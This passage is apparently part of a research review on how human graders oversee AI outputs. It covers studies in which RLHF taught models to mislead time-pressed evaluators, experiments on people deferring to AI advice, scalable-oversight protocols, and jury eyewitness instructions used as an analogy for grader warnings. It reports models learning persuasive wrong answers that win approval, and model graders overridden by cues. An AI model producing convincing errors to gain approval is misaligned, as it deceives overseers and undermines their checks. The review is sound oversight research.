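The panel was small, particularly for programming, but error rates rose for most of its members, not just a few who were easily misled. They rose for nine of the ten programmers. If each programmer had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would have moved in the same direction only about 2% of the time. Among the readers, 71% got worse with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. The ten programmers were students, so we can't tell from their results how experienced software engineers would have done, especially on code from a project they knew well.

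### How far the training reward explains the result

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, using the reference answers and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less. The harm therefore came from rewarding what looks right to people, not from further training in itself.

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the reading task. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not check whether an answer was true. The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model without that information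 can do little except guess and argue well. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, correctness stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

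In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argued that shortening long inputs is common in training, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it. The second argument has some force, since evaluators with three minutes cannot read the whole story either, but they can search it for a quotation and the reward model could not. The reply also doesn't explain why a developer would train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

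Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so their corrected model's remaining wrong answers, about 28% of the total, may also have been more convincing than before. They did not retrain the programming model either. About a third of the programming problems were cut short too, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

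The original experiment is good evidence that screened, paid evaluators accept many persuasive wrong answers when short of time, but much weaker evidence of how often a competent developer will accidentally train a model to give such answers.

### Whether confidence revealed the errors

The evaluators also rated their confidence that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After training, the readers more often marked wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. A supervisor who rechecked only the doubtful verdicts would have missed those errors. The programmers mostly chose 75% when they accepted wrong programs. That rating might have helped identify wrong programs if they had been more confident about correct ones, but Wen and colleagues give this breakdown only for wrong outputs.

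The payments also distorted the programmers' answers. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one earned $2. Answering "unsure" (50%) earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and warn against treating the stated confidences as true probabilities.

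### Wrong advice from newer models

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how a model's wrong answers affect people's confidence. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

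Marcoccia and colleagues report that, among participants with no money at stake, access to AI cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. The accuracy figures pool several experiments, whereas the confidence figures come from the only experiment that measured confidence. Participants rated their confidence after every question, apparently including those they had declined to answer, which may have lowered the average without AI. Any such effect is small, because participants without AI declined 17% of the questions, and even if they had rated all of those at zero, their average for the rest would have been only about 36.

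The accuracy figures also count "I don't know" as not correct, so they don't show the full increase in wrong answers. In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 32% and got 40% wrong. With AI available, they answered 11% correctly, declined 2% and got 87% wrong.

Financial incentives helped a little in that experiment. When participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Both figures were still far below those of people without AI.

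These participants were answering questions themselves, whereas a grader judges someone else's answer. The advice was also almost always wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have deferred less to bad advice than to good. Even so, they cast doubt on how well a "cannot tell" option will work once a grader has seen a fluent answer. An evaluator could ask graders to write down their own answer, or say that they have none, before showing them the model's, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

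In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time in the final conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive.

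Like the participants without feedback, most graders are not told which of their verdicts were wrong, so grading many outputs may not teach them to distrust an unreliable model. Jones and colleagues also found that the models were better at arguing for true answers than false ones only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. A grader who knows the subject may therefore be harder to mislead.

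Neither experiment shows that RLHF has made current models more misleading, because Jones and colleagues instructed their model to argue for wrong answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model could not answer.

### What a report should disclose about hurried graders

When graders work to a time limit, a report should state the limit, how often graders reached it, and how long a careful check takes without one. A limit of three minutes per answer means little unless readers know that the source takes fifteen minutes to read. The report should also say whether graders could search the source, run the code or look things up, because graders who can't do these things can judge only how convincing an output looks.

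Developers should disclose whether they trained the model on human approval, and whether the people or instructions used in training resembled those in the evaluation. If so, a rise in approval could come from better work or more persuasive mistakes. If Wen and colleagues had reported only approval, their programming model would have appeared to improve by 14 points.

The most useful addition is a false acceptance rate, measured by having experts judge a sample of the same outputs without a time limit. The sample must come from the model version that the report describes. The programming evaluators were wrong on 31% of outputs before training and 46% after it, so an error rate measured on the earlier version would have made their later verdicts look much more reliable than they were. The report should give the false rejection rate separately.

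If the report gives graders' confidence, it should explain how the graders were paid and whether they lost pay for answering "cannot tell". It should also compare their confidence on right and wrong verdicts in the hand-checked sample. If they were about equally confident on both, the evaluator would do better to recheck a random selection of verdicts than the least confident ones.

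## Evaluators told that the model is right most of the time

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told evaluators that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The evaluators had internet access and about twenty minutes per question, compared with the three minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues gave their readers. They still became more confident in the model's wrong answers as they researched them.

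This work belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Supervisors often can't recognise the right answer on sight, so researchers design protocols, such as a debate between two models, to expose mistakes. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes, could undermine any of these protocols. Someone who thinks a model is usually right will be inclined to believe each of its answers before checking it.

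### Questioning a model that was right three times in four

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through the research recruitment site Prolific. Each person answered four hard questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned GPT-3.5, typically for about seven minutes per question, and revised their probabilities. They were not allowed to use other sources.

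The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that GPT-3.5 had already answered exactly three of them correctly. Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% on their first guesses to 71% on their final answers, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's answer every time.

This is because participants corrected fewer errors than they introduced. GPT-3.5 originally answered 192 of the 768 questions incorrectly, and participants got 72 of those right. On the 576 questions it had answered correctly, participants failed to give the right answer about 100 times.

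Even the 72 successes were partly due to luck. In 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. This takes skill, but it depends on the model being inconsistent, and Recchia and colleagues doubt it would work on a model that makes the same mistake every time.

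### Reading arguments for both answers

After stating their first probabilities, half of the participants read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before questioning it.

| | Without the arguments | With the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (model alone: 75%) | 69% | 73% |
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

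Only the group without the arguments was significantly less accurate than the model, but this doesn't establish that the arguments raised accuracy. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference in how much each had improved.

The arguments made participants less inclined to follow the model. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. A participant who started at 50% would end at 83% confidence in the model's answer after a log-odds increase of 1.60, and at 74% after an increase of 1.07.

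Participants who had read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the four-point gain in overall accuracy implies a gain of about 16 points on these. This is plausible, because a person who talks only to a mistaken model may never hear the case for the right answer. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The instructions also told only this group that at least one of the two arguments must contain a mistake, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that warning from the effect of the arguments.

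The researchers probably calculated the Brier scores by adding the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the usual score. That would explain why both groups scored worse than 0.25, the usual score for always saying 50%, even though their accuracy suggests they should have done better. On the doubled scale, always saying 50% scores 0.5, and always giving the model's answer a 75% chance scores 0.375. The group that read the arguments did about as well as the 75% strategy, and the other group did better.

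Accuracy counts 51% confidence in the right answer the same as 99%, while the Brier score rewards the more confident answer. Recchia and colleagues reason that the two groups were similarly accurate and the model was usually right, so the people who trusted it more gained more than they lost. With a less reliable model, the other group might have scored better.

But greater trust can't be the whole explanation. Someone who gave the model's answer an 83% chance every time would score 0.388, slightly worse than the 0.375 for giving it 75% every time. To do better than 0.375, the group without the arguments must have been more confident in the model when it was right than when it was wrong. The arguments seem to have weakened trust in both right and wrong answers, and the researchers found no sign that they helped participants tell them apart. Apart from the unplanned result on the model's errors,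 the effect therefore looks more like a threshold shift than better discrimination.

### Twenty minutes of online research

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered the same subjects as before, except that the Lojban questions were about translation instead of grammar. GPT-4 wrote an answer to each question and got 36 right. Participants stated a probability before reading its answer, after reading it, and again after about twenty minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

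The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, again close to what they would have scored by accepting every answer. Ten people did the same work with web searches and no answer from GPT-4, and also averaged 73%. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but their scores were far more spread out. The best two got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two got 24 and 28. Deference would explain why the scores in the main groups were closer together, since people who all adopt the same answers get the same score.

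In both groups, research increased participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though more when it was right. On average, the odds they gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the research, which obscured their increased confidence in wrong answers. Because GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions, anything that strengthened belief in all its answers would raise this average while making people more confident in wrong answers on the remaining quarter.

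Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many counted finding no contradictory evidence as support for the model. One, who was wrong, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another could not settle a legal question and sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

A fruitless search is evidence only to the extent that a search would have found a mistake if there were one. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, that research would expose a wrong answer with probability s, and that it would never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

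0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − s))

Suppose an evaluator starts out 75% confident that the model's answer is right, then checks it and finds no mistake. An expert who would find 80% of mistakes can now be 94% confident. A novice who would find 10% of them should be only 77% confident. Someone with no legal training and twenty minutes to research the rules of evidence is probably closer to the novice.

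Some checks also could not expose a mistake. On one Lojban question, GPT-4 suggested verifying two phrases that appeared in both possible translations. A participant who looked them up would find that GPT-4 had understood them and might trust it more, but would not learn which translation was better. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to steer a novice towards the correct answer. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

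The suggestions may even have done some harm. Participants who received them moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones. The first 67 people to finish were significantly less accurate with the suggestions (72% against 74%). The 39 people in a second wave, who had different pay and instructions, showed no such difference.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, but misleading online sources could also explain it. The internet may be misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 gets wrong, for instance because most websites state a legal rule without its exceptions. People with no prior belief would then also move towards the wrong answer. Showing some participants the model's answer only after their research, or showing them the opposite answer, would help distinguish between the two explanations.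 Until then, the best evidence for bias is the participants' comments, although the researchers chose the published ones for their clarity.

Asking graders to commit to an answer before they see the model's may not stop them from deferring to it. In the experiments, all the participants who saw a model's answer had first stated their own probabilities, and they still deferred. This step might have reduced deference, but nobody skipped it, so there was no comparison to test that. It may also work better for graders who start with an opinion, since these participants were mostly guessing.

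Model graders can show a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested graders that could inspect an AI agent's work and its surroundings. A single plainly worded cue overturned many correct verdicts, and the commercial models changed their verdicts more often when they investigated more. They often found the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it to match the cue. Recchia and colleagues' participants mostly failed to find the evidence, so the two problems may need different remedies.

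### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported more encouraging results. Participants answered four-option exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. Alone, they were right 57.2% of the time. The model scored between 57.2% and 65.6%, depending on how the researchers prompted it, and participants who could talk to it scored 75.4%. They described cross-examining the model, asking it for individual facts and restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. This questioning seemed to expose the model's errors.

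Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

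A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Assume that a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%. If the person defers to a model of accuracy m on every other question, their combined accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × m

This gives 76% with the model's lowest score for m and 80% with its highest. The observed 75.4% is slightly below that range, so the participants need not have detected any errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't.

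The strategy becomes less useful as models improve. People who use it catch errors only on questions they could have answered on their own. A stronger model will make fewer errors on those questions, and its users will give it harder ones, so k will shrink. When k reaches zero, the person approves everything and the combined accuracy equals the model's accuracy.

The transcripts don't prove that participants worked this way. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. Bowman and colleagues also gave participants different questions with and without the model, so nobody can check whether a participant already knew a given answer.

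Results on a second task, QuALITY, suggest that participants checked the model's answers more effectively. They had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words, and scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model. The model alone scored 59.2% to 66.9%. The same formula gives 72% to 77%, so the score alone doesn't rule out deference here either. But the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy, and participants described asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the story. This quick check can expose a wrong answer, whereas a novice in evidence law has no equally simple way to test a legal argument.

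### Deference as a baseline

The usual baseline in this field is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people and models both judge less accurately under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Deferring to such a consultant gives 50% accuracy, so a protocol can beat consultancy without being more accurate than trusting an ordinary model.

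In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so an evaluator who always defers to it is right as often as the model is. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using an oversight protocol had outperformed open consultancy with a leading model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy more fairly than the older studies did, because its consultant doesn't have to argue for false answers. Debate did better in that comparison, but the judges were models, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit.

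The older design still has the advantage of producing many wrong answers, which makes it easier to measure false acceptance precisely. When the model is right three times in four, most of the data comes from answers the judge should accept.

The same baseline is useful for ordinary evaluations. If 90% of a model's outputs are right and graders judge 88% of the outputs correctly, approving everything would have been more accurate. The graders may still be worth employing, because approving everything catches no errors. But a report that gives only the 88% makes the graders look much more discerning than they are.

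### Paying graders to be right

Recchia and colleagues also tested a financial incentive in the preliminary experiment. They told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, on top of a payment of about £18. A participant would earn it if GPT-3.5 could improve its own accuracy on other questions by at least ten percentage points by imitating how the participant questioned the model. Knowing about the bonus did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how far they moved towards the model's answer. Nobody earned it, although one person's method raised GPT-3.5's score from 75% to 84.9%.

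This is weak evidence about the effect of paying graders for correct verdicts, because the bonus depended on what another system did with the conversation later. In the second wave of the main experiment, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, and confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers still rose after research. They changed the instructions at the same time and had no unpaid group in that wave, so the effect of the money is unclear.

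Even a $15 reward gives participants little reason to keep searching. A participant who accepts an answer with a 75% chance of being right can expect to earn $11.25 without any research. If twenty minutes of work raises that chance to 85%, it adds only $1.50. An evaluator most worried about missed errors could pay graders extra for each error they catch, but they might then reject more right answers too.

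### A notice that everyone received

According to the instructions for both experiments, every participant who saw a model's answer also received the statement about its reliability. In the preliminary experiment, a tutorial explained that the assistant was usually right but sometimes made things up, tested whether participants had understood this, and warned them that long explanations can be deceptive. In both waves of the main experiment, the groups with and without GPT-4's suggestions read the same sentence about its answers. The results therefore show how people judge when they have such a notice, but not whether the notice made them more careful, more trusting or neither. Finding that out requires trials that vary the notice.

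This notice may have encouraged deference. It contains a reassurance as well as a warning, and the correct answer to the comprehension question in the preliminary experiment was the reassurance, that the assistant is right most of the time. The notice did not indicate which answers to doubt, so a participant who could do little better than guess, and who had only that information to go on, would sensibly have accepted every answer.

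An evaluator could start by giving graders a more specific notice about which kinds of model output to trust. Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, and their participants reported learning to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Such a notice might not help much, though, because the participants' accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work.

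## Jurors warned about eyewitness evidence

Psychologists who study juries have run experiments that vary both the warning jurors hear and the quality of the evidence, whereas Recchia and colleagues did not vary their notice.

According to The Jury Expert's *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (2013), eyewitness error played a role in 72% of 302 cases in which DNA evidence later cleared a convicted person. Yet *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) cites a survey of 1,838 Americans in which 37% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict, a view shared by none of the 73 experts surveyed.

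### What New Jersey judges tell jurors

In *State v. Henderson* (2011), the New Jersey Supreme Court called for detailed instructions to help juries analyse identifications. It adopted them in July 2012, as announced in New Jersey Courts' *Eyewitness Identification (State v. Henderson)* (2012).

The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording, and that a witness can make errors when perceiving, retaining or recalling an event. The judge also warns that high stress can impair recall and that a visible weapon can draw attention away from the culprit's face. Poor lighting, distance, a disguise or a brief view can also make an identification less reliable.

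The rest concerns police procedure. A line-up should include at least six people or photographs, and the suspect should not stand out. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is, because they might give it away. Police should tell the witness beforehand that the culprit may be absent. If they confirm the witness's choice afterwards, they can give the witness false confidence.

Jurors also hear that no single factor shows that a witness is wrong. But the judge gives them little help in weighing the factors. For example, jurors learn that high stress can impair an identification, but not how much stress counts as high.

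### Fewer convictions on weak and strong evidence

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the instruction on 335 mock jurors recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched a roughly 35-minute video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with strong eyewitness evidence, the officer running the photo line-up didn't know who the suspect was, used eight photographs and warned the witness that the culprit might be absent. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, used five photographs and gave no such warning. The versions differed in ten ways altogether, all favouring the strong one.

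Half of the jurors heard the New Jersey instruction. The others heard a standard instruction based on Florida's, which lists a few general questions, such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

| Share voting guilty | Strong identification | Weak identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 26% of 88 jurors | 23% of 84 jurors |
| New Jersey instruction | 12% of 83 jurors | 9% of 80 jurors |

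The New Jersey instruction lowered convictions by 14 percentage points in both the strong and weak versions. Papailiou and colleagues tested for an interaction and found no sign that the reduction differed between the two (p = 0.84). If convictions on the strong version count as correct acceptances and convictions on the weak version as false ones, the effect was very close to a pure threshold shift, because the criterion rose from 0.69 with the standard instruction to 1.26 with New Jersey's, while d′ changed only from 0.10 to 0.17.

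The interaction test is less conclusive than it looks because the groups were small. Even if the instruction had worked perfectly, cutting convictions to 9% on the weak version and leaving them at 26% on the strong one, a trial of this size would have missed that difference more than half the time. The fall in convictions on the strong version is better evidence of harm, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 26 percentage points.

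Jurors who heard the standard instruction also barely distinguished between the versions, so the New Jersey instruction did not destroy an ability they already had. An older caution, the *Telfaire* instruction, seems to have destroyed that ability in one experiment. As Papailiou and colleagues recount, it cut convictions on strong evidence from 41% to 7%, while convictions on weak evidence stayed at 3%.

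A mock trial also has no true answer to compare with the verdict. A juror could consider the strong identification more reliable and still reasonably acquit in both versions, because one witness's testimony may not be proof beyond reasonable doubt. But jurors also rated, on a six-point scale, how much the witness had influenced them, and those ratings didn't depend on the quality of the identification either.

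Later experiments also found that the instruction doesn't help jurors tell strong identifications from weak ones, but they did not find that it reduces convictions. In *Henderson Instructions*, 468 adults watched a simulated trial. The instruction made them more sceptical of the identification in general but did not change their verdicts. Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, also found no effect on verdicts. Their jurors responded to the quality of the police procedure without help, but not to how well the witness could have seen the culprit.

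Expert witnesses can explain the research at greater length, but they have had similar trouble. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in ten of them, but jurors became better at judging witnesses in only two of the eight studies that could measure this.

### Teaching jurors a procedure

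Richard Wise, a psychologist and lawyer at the University of North Dakota, developed a method called I-I-Eye, for interview, identification and eyewitness. Jurors first ask whether the police interviewed the witness properly, for instance without leading questions, and then whether they ran the line-up properly. If either step was seriously biased, jurors should assume that the testimony is inaccurate unless the witness had an unusually good view or other evidence strongly supports it. They consider the conditions at the scene only if the testimony passes this test, and they finish with questions about its likely accuracy.

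The Jury Expert reports a test by Wise and three colleagues with 293 psychology students. Each student viewed one of three sets of 24 slides, then read a 27-page trial transcript with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification. The first set taught I-I-Eye. The second explained five factors that the US Supreme Court has told jurors to consider, including how good a view the witness had and how confident the witness was. The third covered jurors' general duties.

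Helm ran a similar comparison with 411 British adults, who read a short murder case based on two witnesses. In the strong version, both witnesses linked the defendant to the attack immediately and independently. In the weak version, one witness identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other did so only after hearing his name from the first. Eight memory experts read the weak version, and all said they would acquit.

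Some of Helm's participants first read a basic warning that honest and convincing witnesses can be wrong, and that a witness can mistakenly identify someone they have seen or heard about elsewhere. Others read a "training direction" that described research on how false memories form and gave examples. The rest read neither.

| Experiment | What jurors received | Guilty, strong evidence | Guilty, weak evidence |
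|---|---|---|---|
| The Jury Expert | General duties | 30% | 30% |
| | Five factors | 27% | 36% |
| | I-I-Eye | 55% | 16% |
| Helm | Nothing | 72% | 41% |
| | Basic warning | about 75% | about 26% |
| | Training direction | 73% | 24% |

I-I-Eye raised convictions on strong evidence, which a general warning could not do. Overall, the students who learned it convicted slightly more often than the others, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their d′ was about 1.1, compared with zero for students who learned only about general duties.

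However, the I-I-Eye slides stressed interviews and line-ups, and the transcripts differed only in how the police had conducted these, so the students may have learned exactly what to look for. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Papailiou and colleagues varied nearly the same things in a similar case, and the New Jersey instruction covered most of them. In two later experiments with about 650 people in total, I-I-Eye helped jurors recognise strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak.

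Helm concludes that the training direction worked better than the basic warning. The training significantly reduced convictions on weak evidence, although the interaction test fell short of significance (p = 0.096). The warning had no significant effect on verdicts, but a significant result for only one of the two doesn't show that they differed. The table's figures for the warning, which are estimated from Helm's other percentages, suggest that it did almost as well as the training. The training had a clearer advantage in what people learned. After reading it, 71% agreed that witnesses sometimes identify someone they have seen in another context, compared with 49% of those who read nothing.

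### What separates a useful instruction from a general warning

The I-I-Eye result suggests that jurors need a method for sorting good evidence from bad. The New Jersey instruction lists many ways a witness could be wrong. Some will apply to almost any crime, so a juror who counts them will doubt almost every witness. With I-I-Eye, jurors work through the questions in order and learn what to conclude when the police have failed a step.

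*Sensitizing Jurors to Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Eyewitness Identification* (Jones, 2015) provides some support for this explanation. After finding that no version of the New Jersey instruction improved discrimination, Jones borrowed two features from I-I-Eye, shortening the instruction and adding prompts about how each factor affects accuracy. Jurors who heard the new version responded more to how well the witness could have seen the culprit than jurors who heard the original did.

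Helm's basic warning may also have helped, although it contained no procedure. Participants read it before the evidence, and it named the fault in the weak version, which was that the witness had seen or heard about the defendant elsewhere. Telling jurors early enough about a specific fault to look for may therefore be sufficient when the case has only one important weakness.

Papailiou and colleagues suggest other reasons for the New Jersey instruction's poor results. It took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the standard one, and its length alone may have worried jurors. Jurors may also have taken it as a hint that the judge distrusted the witness. If this second explanation is right, Papailiou and colleagues predict, I-I-Eye would also produce general scepticism if a judge delivered it. Jones's result counts somewhat against that, since the revised version was also a judicial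 instruction. But the experiments differ in timing, length and format as well as content. A cleaner test would present the same facts either as a list or as a procedure, at the same length and the same point in the trial.

Jurors may also need conspicuous differences in the evidence before instructions help them. When Jones, Bergold and Penrod varied eight factors one at a time in two experiments, neither the factors nor the instructions affected jurors. Instructions helped only when the researchers combined several factors into extremely good or extremely poor identifications.

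A method for helping jurors judge eyewitnesses can only be as good as the cues it teaches them to use. New Jersey jurors are told that a witness's confidence is generally an unreliable guide to accuracy. *Improving Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Confidence Inflation Using a Visual Aid*, by contrast, treats confidence as informative if police recorded it at the first identification and ran the procedure fairly, so jurors who learn to ignore all confidence will lose that information.

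Papailiou and colleagues propose that judges could read the line-up warning only when the police had broken the rules. New Jersey Courts' *Identification* (2017), the version for identifications made only in court, already leaves the judge to choose the appropriate factors. If judges chose which warnings to give, jurors would have less need to tell reliable identifications from unreliable ones themselves, but this would help only if judges are good at making that distinction.

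### The case for fewer convictions

The New Jersey instruction may be worth using even if it only makes jurors more cautious. Papailiou and colleagues cite the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In WGBH's *A Judge's Guidance Makes Jurors Suspicious of Any Eyewitness* (2016), Alan Zegas, a defence lawyer in one of the cases that led to the instruction, puts the ratio at a thousand to one and thinks it is entirely right to be sceptical of eyewitnesses.

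This argument is strongest if jurors trust all eyewitnesses too much, because reducing trust in all of them would then correct the error. The survey Helm cites suggests that many people do trust them too much. But the mock jurors who heard the standard instruction were hardly credulous, since only about a quarter voted to convict.

A crude calculation can treat every conviction on the weak version as wrongful and every acquittal on the strong version as a mistake. At Blackstone's ratio, the New Jersey instruction is then worthwhile if more than about 9% of cases are weak, but if more than about 12% are weak, acquitting everyone would be better still. At Zegas's ratio, one weak case in 750 would be enough to justify acquitting everyone.

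The instruction therefore beats both the standard instruction and a rule against convicting on such evidence only within a narrow range. That range widens when jurors are better at telling strong cases from weak ones. At the conviction rates of the students who learned I-I-Eye, acquitting everyone would be better only if more than about 26% of cases were weak. Anyone who gives great weight to wrongful convictions, but still wants trials to convict some people, has good reason to prefer teaching jurors a method for judging the evidence over giving them a general warning.

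### From jurors to graders

The jury research suggests giving people who grade model outputs a specific check instead of the warning "this answer may contain mistakes." Wen and colleagues' programmers, who accepted many faulty programs after running a few simple tests, might have done better if told to try an empty input and the largest one the problem allows, though no jury experiment can confirm this. Researchers have studied eyewitnesses for decades, but a new round of training can change a model's typical mistakes, so evaluators would have to keep the checks up to date.

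Evaluators should also test whether graders can use the instruction, not just ask whether they understood it. The jurors in Papailiou and colleagues' study rated their own understanding at about 5.5 out of 6 with either instruction.

A juror gives one verdict, whereas a grader may give hundreds. In most of these experiments, no juror saw both a strong and a weak identification, so jurors had nothing to compare the evidence with. Graders see good and bad outputs side by side, which may make the differences easier to notice. They may also forget a warning by the fiftieth output, which an experiment with one verdict per person can't show. But repeated verdicts let an evaluator calculate each grader's d′ and criterion, and see whether a warning affects only a few graders.

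Jurors and most graders don't find out which of their verdicts were wrong. This is hard to change for jurors because the truth about a crime often remains unknown. An evaluator can mix hand-checked outputs into the graders' work and reveal the correct verdict after each one, although such feedback helped Bowman and colleagues' participants very little. Hand-checked outputs also remove the main weakness of the mock trials, because the evaluator can count actual errors instead of assuming that a strong identification should lead to a conviction.

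Real jurors deliberate, while graders usually work alone. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom*, mock jurors deliberated in 79 juries of five to nine people, and the New Jersey instruction changed neither their individual verdicts nor the juries' verdicts. If about half of the juries heard it, the experiment would probably have missed a change of less than about 30 percentage points in the juries' conviction rate. The juries convicted more often when police had followed good procedure, but they also convicted more often when conditions at the scene were worse, even though jurors discussed both. Zhuge and colleagues' experts settled their differences by debate, but they could check the code to see who was right, whereas a jury has only the witness's account of what happened.

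## People warned that an AI adviser makes mistakes

A human grader who confirms or overturns a model grader's verdict is taking advice from a machine. Warnings about this advice resemble the warnings judges give jurors, but they are easier to test because the researcher supplies the advice and knows which parts are wrong.

### An invented disease and a biased adviser

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 616 people in total. Participants imagined they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in pictures of tissue samples, which contained dark and light cells. Some participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the others learned that a majority of light cells did. The cells were split 80/20, 70/30 or 60/40, with either colour in the majority. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

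In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples while a simulated AI system displayed an answer, "positive" or "negative", above each one. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about 10. All ten errors were on one kind of sample, those with 40% dark cells in the first experiment. None of the errors appeared in the first ten samples, so that participants wouldn't lose trust in the AI immediately.

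In the second phase, participants classified 25 samples without the AI. Five were of the kind the AI had always got wrong, so errors on these would suggest that people had learned to make the same mistake. Another five were evenly split and had no right answer.

The task was easy. In the third experiment, people who worked without the AI misclassified only about 3% of the first 60 samples, while the AI misclassified about 16.7%, so participants would have done better to ignore it. Vicente and Matute respond that organisations also introduce AI to save time or staff, sometimes in work that people do more accurately than the AI.

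### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

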